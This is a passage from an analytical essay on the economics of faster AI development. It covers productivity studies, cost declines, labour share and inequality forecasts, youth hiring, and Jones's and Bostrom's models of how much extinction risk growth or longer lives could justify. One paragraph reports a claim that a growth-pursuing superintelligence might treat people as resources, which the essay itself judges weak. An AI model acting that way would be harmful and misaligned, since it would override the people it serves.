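A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The study examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's output before and after they started, while allowing for changes that affected everyone.

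The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its old level in the estimate with the strictest controls. The announcement itself made little difference. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't merely splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat.

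Reviewers took on much of the extra work. Each one handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company may have avoided a bottleneck partly by checking less carefully, and any resulting problems could take longer than the study period to appear. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

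Other firms have the same review problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity without an equal rise in software output. Where firms used AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Whether slow adoption makes a faster frontier pointless

These studies bear on premise 2, that faster development will bring the benefits sooner. If firms are still learning to use the models they have, better models may add little for now.

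Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the general version of this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. They criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want to make AI fit them.

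Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think this should prompt discussion of whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might work differently, whereas many sceptics treat the delay as settling the matter. On this view, someone who wants cures sooner should put at least as much effort into improving trials as into improving AI models.

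However, a long delay before adoption does not by itself refute premise 2. Suppose hospitals take five years to adopt any new scan-reading model. If the model arrives in 2028 instead of 2029, patients still benefit a year earlier, in 2033 instead of 2034.

The objection is much stronger when the limit is capacity. If trial sites can test only 100 drugs a year and already have 300 good candidates waiting, another 50 will produce more cures only if some are better than those waiting and are tested first. Similarly, if a hospital can manage only one major software change every three years, faster AI development gives it a better model to choose at the next change. That matters a great deal if current models are poor at the job, but hardly at all if they are already good enough.

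Code review is a limit of this second kind, because a company has only so many reviewers. The study by He and colleagues is also a rare direct test of whether better models help. Anthropic released three stronger models during the study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and the gain for AI users was not clearly larger after any of them. AI had barely raised output in the company's older code.

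That is only weak evidence against premise 2. The usage records don't show which model a developer was using, and the company took up each new model some time after its release. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also climbed fastest after the November release, so the better model may have changed how programmers worked before it changed how much they produced.

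### Cheaper versions of old abilities

Advocates of faster development can reply that it also helps slow adopters by making existing abilities cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

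At that rate, an AI service that costs a hospital $130,000 this year would cost $10,000 next year. The price falls fastest when an ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, stresses that frontier models outperform older ones and also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

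When the price of AI falls, the cost of finished work falls by a smaller percentage. Suppose a task costs $1 in AI fees and $10 for a person to check the result. A 13-fold fall in the fee cuts the total from $11 to about $10.08, a saving of 8%. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article notes that the cost of open-ended work includes failed attempts and human approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. Another reader suspects that AI companies are selling at a loss, in which case investors are paying for part of the price drop.

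The price fall is also a better argument for continued research than for racing to build the most capable model. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If both figures are right, other causes, such as better chips and competition between sellers, account for a further fourfold fall. Much of the price fall could continue under a rule that limited only the strongest systems. Such a rule would still slow the fall somewhat, because developers often use a strong model to train smaller, cheaper ones. Rule-makers would also find it hard to separate progress on price from progress on capability, since an algorithm that makes an old ability cheaper usually makes a new one cheaper too.

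### Benefits that need the strongest models

Some benefits don't depend on thousands of organisations changing how they work. One laboratory with one very capable model can make a scientific discovery that everyone else can then use. When the strongest models arrive directly affects how soon benefits of this kind come.

The strongest reply to the diffusion objection is that AI can speed up research, and some evidence supports it. Carollo and colleagues think this is already happening. Their examples include OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Navier–Stokes result supports the case for stronger general models better than AlphaFold does, because DeepMind built AlphaFold for one scientific problem, and a country could fund more systems like it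 without speeding up general-purpose AI.

How quickly a discovery helps people depends on the field. Other mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, and a software company can adopt a faster algorithm within weeks. A new drug still has to go through trials and manufacturing. So the reply is most convincing in mathematics and computing, while many of the benefits that advocates emphasise most are in medicine.

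Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI's success on problems with checkable answers carries over to open-ended research. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers about AI, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and a better result would strengthen the case that frontier models themselves can lead to earlier discoveries.

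### Productivity that arrives late

Advocates can reply by pointing to the slow payoff from earlier technologies, the same history that made the surveyed economists cautious about AI. Firms bought large numbers of computers between the 1970s and the 1990s, but He and colleagues note that these purchases paid off only where firms also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more employees make decisions. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, likewise argues that such transformations take time and that officials should look for early signs in businesses as well as in the data.

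If AI follows the same path, one would expect small gains in 2026 even if it later transforms the economy. A firm reorganising around AI pays for training and failed experiments now and gets most of the extra output later. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the gain was 12% at first and much larger after months of use, which fits this pattern on a small scale.

The history supports premise 1 more than premise 2. It explains why large benefits might not show up yet, but it also supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that the speed of reorganisation determines how soon they arrive. Better models would bring the benefits forward only if they made firms reorganise sooner, and they could instead lead firms to delay. A firm that expects an AI service to cost a thirteenth as much next year has a reason to put off reorganising its work around this year's version, although waiting would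 also delay its employees' first months of practice by a year.

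## Who receives the gains from growth

Premise 3 is that the benefits of AI will reach people widely. Growth figures can't establish that, because they measure totals and averages. If one person in a room of ten gains $1 million and the other nine lose $10,000 each, average income in the room rises by $91,000.

According to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, AI can replace people at work, but it can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour. The paper calls the net effect uncertain.

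### How output can rise while pay does not

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and companies. Suppose workers receive 60 of the 100 units of output an economy produces, and AI then raises output by half.

| | Output | Labour share | Workers' pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
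| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Labour share holds | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| Labour share falls to 40% | 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| Labour share falls to 30% | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |

If workers receive 60% of output and output grows by half, their total pay rises only if their share stays above 40%. Faster growth leaves more room for the share to fall. If output tripled, total pay would rise as long as workers kept more than 20%, but fast growth doesn't guarantee that they would keep that much. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute.

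A falling labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital, because people would get back as shareholders what they lost as workers. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own about 71% of the wealth.

Cheaper goods can make up for lower pay, but only up to a point. If prices fall by 20%, someone who still earns $40,000 can buy what $50,000 used to buy. Someone whose income has dropped from $40,000 to $20,000 would need prices to halve to buy as much as before. Prices would also have to fall for the things that person spends the most on, and AI may do little to make land or housing cheaper.

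### What the forecasters expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues included questions about labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and the share of wealth that the richest tenth of households own. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Participation, as expected | Participation, rapid AI progress | Top tenth's wealth, as expected | Top tenth's wealth, rapid AI progress |
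|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75% | 80% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75% | 80% |

Ageing would lower labour force participation even if AI progress is slow, and economists forecast a rate of 59.2% in that case. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of about four percentage points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI. The economists' combined answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% under rapid progress. The harm depends on what income the people who leave the labour force would have, since leaving is not a hardship for those with enough money to stop working.

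If AI progress is rapid, the superforecasters expect almost no change in the top tenth's share of US wealth, while the other groups expect it to reach 80%, a level last seen in 1939, according to Karger and colleagues. If the other groups are right, everyone else would own 20% instead of 25%. The economists expect the economy to be 25% larger in that scenario. If wealth grew in proportion, the 20% share would be worth the same as the 25% share would have been, and the top tenth would own all the extra wealth.

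The income forecasts are less lopsided. Economists expect the labour share to fall from 55% in 2025 to 50% by 2050, or to 45% if progress is rapid. Combined with their growth forecasts, those figures imply that rapid progress would raise total pay by about 13% and income from capital by about 38%. With rapid progress, they expect the median household to have $100,000 a year in today's money, about 7% more than they otherwise forecast but a much smaller gain than the growth figures suggest. The AI experts expect a labour share of only 40% and a median income of $95,000. The economists don't expect rapid progress to make people happier. They forecast average life satisfaction of 6.5 out of 10, slightly below the 2024 figure of 6.7.

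Of six policies in the survey, the economists most favoured retraining workers in occupations at high risk of automation, with up to $25,000 a year for two years, which about 72% supported. Longer and more generous unemployment insurance had the support of 62%, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult had 37%. A guaranteed federal job was supported by 14% of the economists and 57% of the public.

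These preferences are a poor guide to what economists would want if AI took over most work. The economists stated them without being given a specific scenario, and they thought rapid progress unlikely. They expected retraining to raise participation by one percentage point in 2030 under rapid progress, less than half the difference in participation they forecast between slow and rapid progress that year. Several doubted that retraining programmes could keep up with automation.

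### Young workers in 2026

Recent studies from the United States, France and Canada find no broad loss of jobs to AI, but they disagree about whether it has made a first job harder to get. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations with people their age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the highly exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. Employment in the highly exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, and roughly half of that gap came from the less exposed group's growth.

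Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers fared worst in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces easily.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that higher interest rates, rather than AI, explain the first version of these results, published in 2025. That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, long after rates peaked. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard,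 which Karger and colleagues cite, found a similar decline among young workers but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms using it would probably have cut back most.

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are also ending, as existing staff stay in their jobs, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as one would otherwise expect.

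In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in the jobs that AI could most easily replace (from 3.2% to 3%). These Statistics Canada figures, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in exposed occupations have had more trouble getting work, but that trend dates from 2019, before generative AI could have started it.

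AI is a plausible cause of part of the American and French declines, but the Canadian results show that other causes can easily produce the same pattern. Even a modest effect on hiring could do lasting harm that would barely show in national employment figures. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, cites a large body of research finding that people who start work when demand is weak can have lower earnings and employment for years afterwards.

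### The post-growth criticism

Some critics object to growth as a goal, as well as to how the gains are divided. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) draws on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. Post-growth economists argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway.

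The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy can be misaligned too, because companies that compete for profit and market share have reasons to put speed ahead of safety, replace workers and leave others to deal with environmental damage. They say AI built by such companies will serve the same ends. They also warn that a superintelligence pursuing endless growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion. This warning is the weakest part of their argument, because developers train models to complete tasks and follow instructions, and the paper doesn't show how a country's pursuit of GDP would become a model's goal. The point about company incentives doesn't depend on this warning.

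The environmental objection depends on how fast the economy grows. O'Neill and colleagues stress the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. At 3.5% growth, output doubles in about 20 years, so resource use per unit of output must halve in that time to keep total use constant. At 30% growth, it must halve in under three years. Anyone who expects explosive growth therefore has to explain how efficiency would improve that quickly, or how the economy would get around environmental limits.

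O'Neill and colleagues also question whether automation will improve working life. Using 2013 estimates of how easily 417 occupations could be automated, they found that the easiest jobs to automate tended to be less satisfying. With 2023 estimates, that pattern weakened or reversed, because generative AI also threatens work that people enjoy, such as teaching. The researchers prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without purpose. They would also cap resource use, tax wealth, place AI companies under collective ownership, and favour AI tools over systems that act on their own.

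### The reply that growth can be shared

Supporters of growth can accept much of this list. A cap on emissions or a tax on pollution still lets an economy grow as far as cleaner technology allows. They would reject the idea that rich countries already have enough, and point out that curing a disease benefits people at any level of income.

Advocates' best argument concerns poor countries, which post-growth economists exempt from their criticism of growth. An extra $1,000 a year raises the income of someone living on $2,000 by 50%, compared with 1.25% for someone on $80,000. Growth that reaches poor people therefore does far more good per dollar, even on a view that gives the worst off no special priority. Cheap AI could bring them medical advice or tutoring they could never afford from a professional.

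But growth in rich countries may not reach poorer ones. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI favours dominant firms in the most developed economies and makes it harder for poorer countries to catch up in the ways they did in the twentieth century. A call centre in Manila may close because of software whose owners live in California, and the Philippine government can't easily tax those owners.

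Within one country, taxes can in principle turn unequal growth into a gain for everyone. In the worst row of the first table, workers lose 15 units and owners gain 65. Taxing about 23% of the owners' gain and giving it to workers would cover the workers' loss. Taxing half would leave workers with 77.5 units, up from 60, and owners with 72.5, up from 40. This assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output or drive capital abroad. Karger and colleagues cite work by Bastani and Waldenström, who find that taxing capital becomes more important as pay shrinks, but is difficult in practice for open economies.

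In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho doubts that governments can pursue growth first and share the gains later. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, when their factories and armies needed large numbers of people. If machines did that work, the people who owned them would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since most no longer work but still receive large public transfers, partly because they vote. Their votes protect them only as long as elections can constrain the owners of AI, and Carvalho thinks elections might lose that power.

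### Whether unequal gains are a reason to slow down

If growth would leave the same people behind whenever it came, delaying it by a year would only postpone the same unequal result, along with any gains for the poor. In that case, inequality is a reason for redistribution rather than delay. Many of the surveyed economists seem to have agreed. They expected AI to increase inequality, but 56% supported federal spending of about $120 billion a year to speed up AI research and infrastructure.

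Speed can itself add to workers' losses. Suppose an occupation will lose half its jobs, and 4% of its workers retire or leave by choice each year. If the decline takes 25 years, it removes about 2.7% of jobs a year, and employers can manage it by hiring less. If it takes five years, it removes about 13% a year, and most of those jobs disappear through dismissals. The slower decline still hurts young people who wanted to enter the occupation, but it gives them more time to choose another. A two-year retraining course is also less risky when the new job is likely to outlast the course.

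This puts premises 2 and 3 in tension. Slow adoption delays AI's benefits but also gives workers time to adjust, so an advocate who wants firms to reorganise quickly has more need of a plan for the people those firms displace. The speed of adoption matters most here, and a government can influence it without limiting frontier research, for example by paying firms to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. If Carvalho is right about political power, governments should also pass the taxes and ownership rules early, while workers can still bargain because employers need them.

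## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Premise 4 holds that the benefits of AI outweigh the added risk. Testing it against the worst risk requires deciding how much extra income would justify a chance of everyone dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies standard economic tools to this question. It finds that the acceptable risk ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending mainly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer and on whether AI also helps people live longer.

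### The value of a year of life

Extra money benefits people less the richer they are. Economists call this diminishing returns to consumption, where consumption means the goods and services a person uses. A number called gamma describes how quickly the returns diminish. If gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. If gamma is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if gamma is 3, to an eighth.

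When gamma is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. Suppose *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's US average, and being dead counts as zero. Jones's formulas for the wellbeing *u*(*c*) that a person gets from a year of life then become:

- gamma = 1: *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*
- gamma = 2: *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

When gamma is 2, the average American gets 6 units of utility a year today, and someone with infinite wealth would get 7. Utility has no ceiling when gamma is 1, but each doubling of consumption adds only about 0.7 units.

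Both formulas start from 6 because Jones fits them to the value that US policymakers put on a life, around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. In symbols, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. As people get richer, *v*(*c*) rises, because they have a better life to lose and gain less from extra money. With gamma at 2, *v*(*c*) equals 7*c* − 1, so doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises it from 6 to 13. The $10 million figure was meant for small risks to individuals, such as those from traffic or pollution, and people might not accept the same tradeoff for a large risk to everyone.

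### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If society survives, consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached.

One more year of AI has an expected cost of δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of extinction times the wellbeing it would destroy. The gain is *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), the extra consumption times what each unit of it is worth. Both apply to everyone and last for ever, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. Continuing makes sense while the gain exceeds the cost. Dividing both by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the stopping rule:

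stop when *v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/δ, is 10. People should then use AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six times today.

| Gamma | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

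With gamma at 1, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is about two in three. With gamma at 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the AI should never run. This holds for any gamma, which affects how long to continue but not whether to start. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off. An adviser would need a precise estimate of the risk, because with gamma at 1, raising it from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from forty years of AI to none.

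In the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), the transcript of a talk, Jones says there is "no way" he would take the one-in-three gamble, and concludes that his own gamma must be higher than 1.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's richer model, the only choice is to adopt AI permanently or never, and the extinction risk comes once, at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest one-time risk worth taking.

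| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With gamma at 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because it can only raise people's wellbeing from 6 units to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that gain. So even if forecasts of explosive growth are right, they add little to the case for accepting a risk of extinction. With gamma at exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

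A smaller increase in growth would justify much less risk. If AI permanently raised growth from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, in line with the economists' forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the model with gamma at 2 would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 1.2%.

Longer lives can justify far more extinction risk than higher incomes can. Jones explains that lives saved and lives risked are "in the same units", so greater wealth does not make the years gained less valuable relative to the years risked. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying this year. If AI cuts that to 0.5% but adds a 0.4% chance of extinction, the person is slightly safer, even without counting any benefit from growth.

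The same reasoning explains most of the 29% figure. In the model, a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate make the future worth about 50 years of life at today's value. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. A gamble that offers 67 years instead of 50 breaks even at a 25% risk of death, and faster growth accounts for the remaining 4 percentage points.

A lower discount rate greatly increases the effect of longer lives on the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with gamma at 2, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Halving mortality brings the total discount almost to zero, which makes the future with longer lives worth about eleven times as much as the future without them. The difference is this large partly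 because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and lives twice as long, he finds that a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

### How much depends on medicine

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. With gamma at 2 or 3, either risk would be too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but well within the acceptable range if AI also halved mortality.

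Halving mortality would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and the model assumes this happens at once and only with AI. Both assumptions favour AI. If the cures took 20 years to reach people, the acceptable risk with gamma at 2 would fall from 29% to about 23%. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality after 50 years without AI, the acceptable risk would fall to about 12%, still more than twice what growth alone could justify.

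Delay matters even more for growth. According to a Princeton summary of Jones's work with Tonetti, weak links may hold back explosive growth for 75 years. If AI brought 10% growth only after 75 years but the extinction risk came now, the acceptable risk would be about 0.25% instead of 4.9%. This seriously challenges Jones's earlier examples, in which growth starts at once.

### Whether wellbeing has a ceiling

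Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which an AI takes over and the economy grows about as fast as computing power, 20–30% a year. With a realistic level of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid even a low risk of extinction. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to build such an AI. This result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

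One objection to the ceiling is that it assumes money will always buy the same kinds of things. No king in 1700 could buy antibiotics at any price, so the best life that money can buy has improved since then. The economist Phil Trammell, interviewed by Epoch AI, points out that new goods can reverse the usual pattern, making people less willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer. Suppose AI gave everyone infinite wealth and new goods raised the ceiling from 7 units a year to 10. With gamma at 2, the acceptable risk would rise from about 7% to 35%. An advocate of acceleration who relies on growth can therefore make a stronger case by describing new things people could do or enjoy than by forecasting a higher GDP.

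### One planner for everyone

Jones's models assume that a single planner adds up everyone's wellbeing and that everyone consumes the same amount, but real people differ in how much they would gain. With gamma at 2 and 10% growth, someone with half of average US consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, while someone with twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones therefore suggests that poorer countries may be more willing than rich ones to take risks with AI.

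That suggestion is reasonable, but Jones's formulas can't show how much more willing. With gamma at 2, they give a negative value to any life on less than about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and most of them plainly want to live.

Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. A founder whose gamma is near 1 would accept a 35% extinction risk for 10% growth, while an employee whose gamma is 3 would accept 1.9%. If the founder goes ahead, both face the same risk. If the gains go mostly to owners of capital, as the surveyed economists expected, most people would bear the full risk for a smaller share of the growth.

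The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. An individual faces a 10% chance of dying either way. But a population can recover within a few generations of losing a tenth of its people, whereas extinction is permanent. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse for this kind of reason, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

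### Growth without AI, and a year of safety work

Jones's simpler model assumes that growth stops when the AI is switched off. This overstates the harm of switching it off, because rich economies would probably keep growing without it. If consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve anyway. With a 1% yearly risk and gamma at 1, the best length of AI use falls from 40 years to 15 at a 4% discount rate, or to 10 at a 2% rate. With gamma at 2, it falls from 4.5 years to zero at either rate. If AI brought 30% growth instead of 10%, using it for two or three years would still be worthwhile.

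Jones lists safety work among the things his two models leave out. He writes that it may be best to delay using AI while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply calculations like his only once it can't be lowered further. Adding a one-year delay to the richer model, with gamma at 2 and 10% growth, shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

| One-time risk if people adopt AI now | A year's delay pays if it cuts the risk below | The same, if AI also halves mortality |
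|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.88% | 3.42% |
| 1% | 0.82% | 0.36% |

A small improvement in safety justifies a year's delay if growth is the only benefit, but waiting gives up much more if AI would also halve mortality. In that case, if the extinction risk is already down to 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove nearly two-thirds of it to justify the delay. Someone who expects great medical benefits from AI and thinks the risk is low therefore has a coherent reason to oppose even a short delay. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should accept the delay if a year's work could remove about a seventh of it.

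### Buying safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI will be built and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a mortality risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile.

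Jones accepts that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Doctors could also measure the death rate from Covid, while estimates of AI risk are informed guesses.

His other argument uses the value of a life directly. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over the next 20 years, a country could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year to remove it completely. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

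Safety spending may remove only part of the risk, or none. Jones built a model to allow for this and ran it 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

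The model's assumptions don't seem to support an average as high as 8.1%. In its central case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost $85,000 per person. The model appears to count the effect of ten years' spending on the risk but only one year of the cost.

A smaller budget is easier to defend. In his 2025 talk, Jones guessed that the world was spending about $1 billion a year on AI safety and said that $100 billion would be easy to justify. If the United States alone paid for it, $100 billion a year would be about $300 a person. Ten years of that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. Nobody knows whether safety research could achieve that, but this requirement is much less demanding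 than the one in the model's central case.

A strong case for spending on safety doesn't show how fast AI should develop. In the spending model, the danger arrives after a set number of years and income doesn't depend on when AI arrives, so the model can't compare fast and slow schedules. Safety spending can even strengthen the case for speed. Under the stopping rule, lowering the yearly risk from 2% to 1% changes the recommendation from never using AI to using it for years. But if safety work needs time as well as money, a larger budget may not be enough without a slower schedule.

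Jones proposes a very large tax on the chips used to train AI, perhaps ten times their price, with the revenue going to safety research. He told a San Francisco Fed audience that the tax would also delay the best outcomes, and that he would "like to cure cancer sooner rather than later".

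## The lives lost while waiting for advanced AI

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year without it would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In Jones's models, longer lives can justify far more extinction risk than higher incomes can. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait for AI to become safer if they are dying in the meantime. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, including extinction caused by AI. Here he takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, so he leaves out future generations.

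### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of building superintelligence compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that the comparison treats not playing as safe, when everyone alive today will die of something. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

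He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and will almost certainly die within months. The operation carries a much higher risk of death that day but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but may die first.

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when:

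(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%.

Both thresholds compare having superintelligence with never having it, so they bear on premise 4 but don't show that anyone should hurry.

### How long to wait

For the timing decision, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The wait that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy is then:

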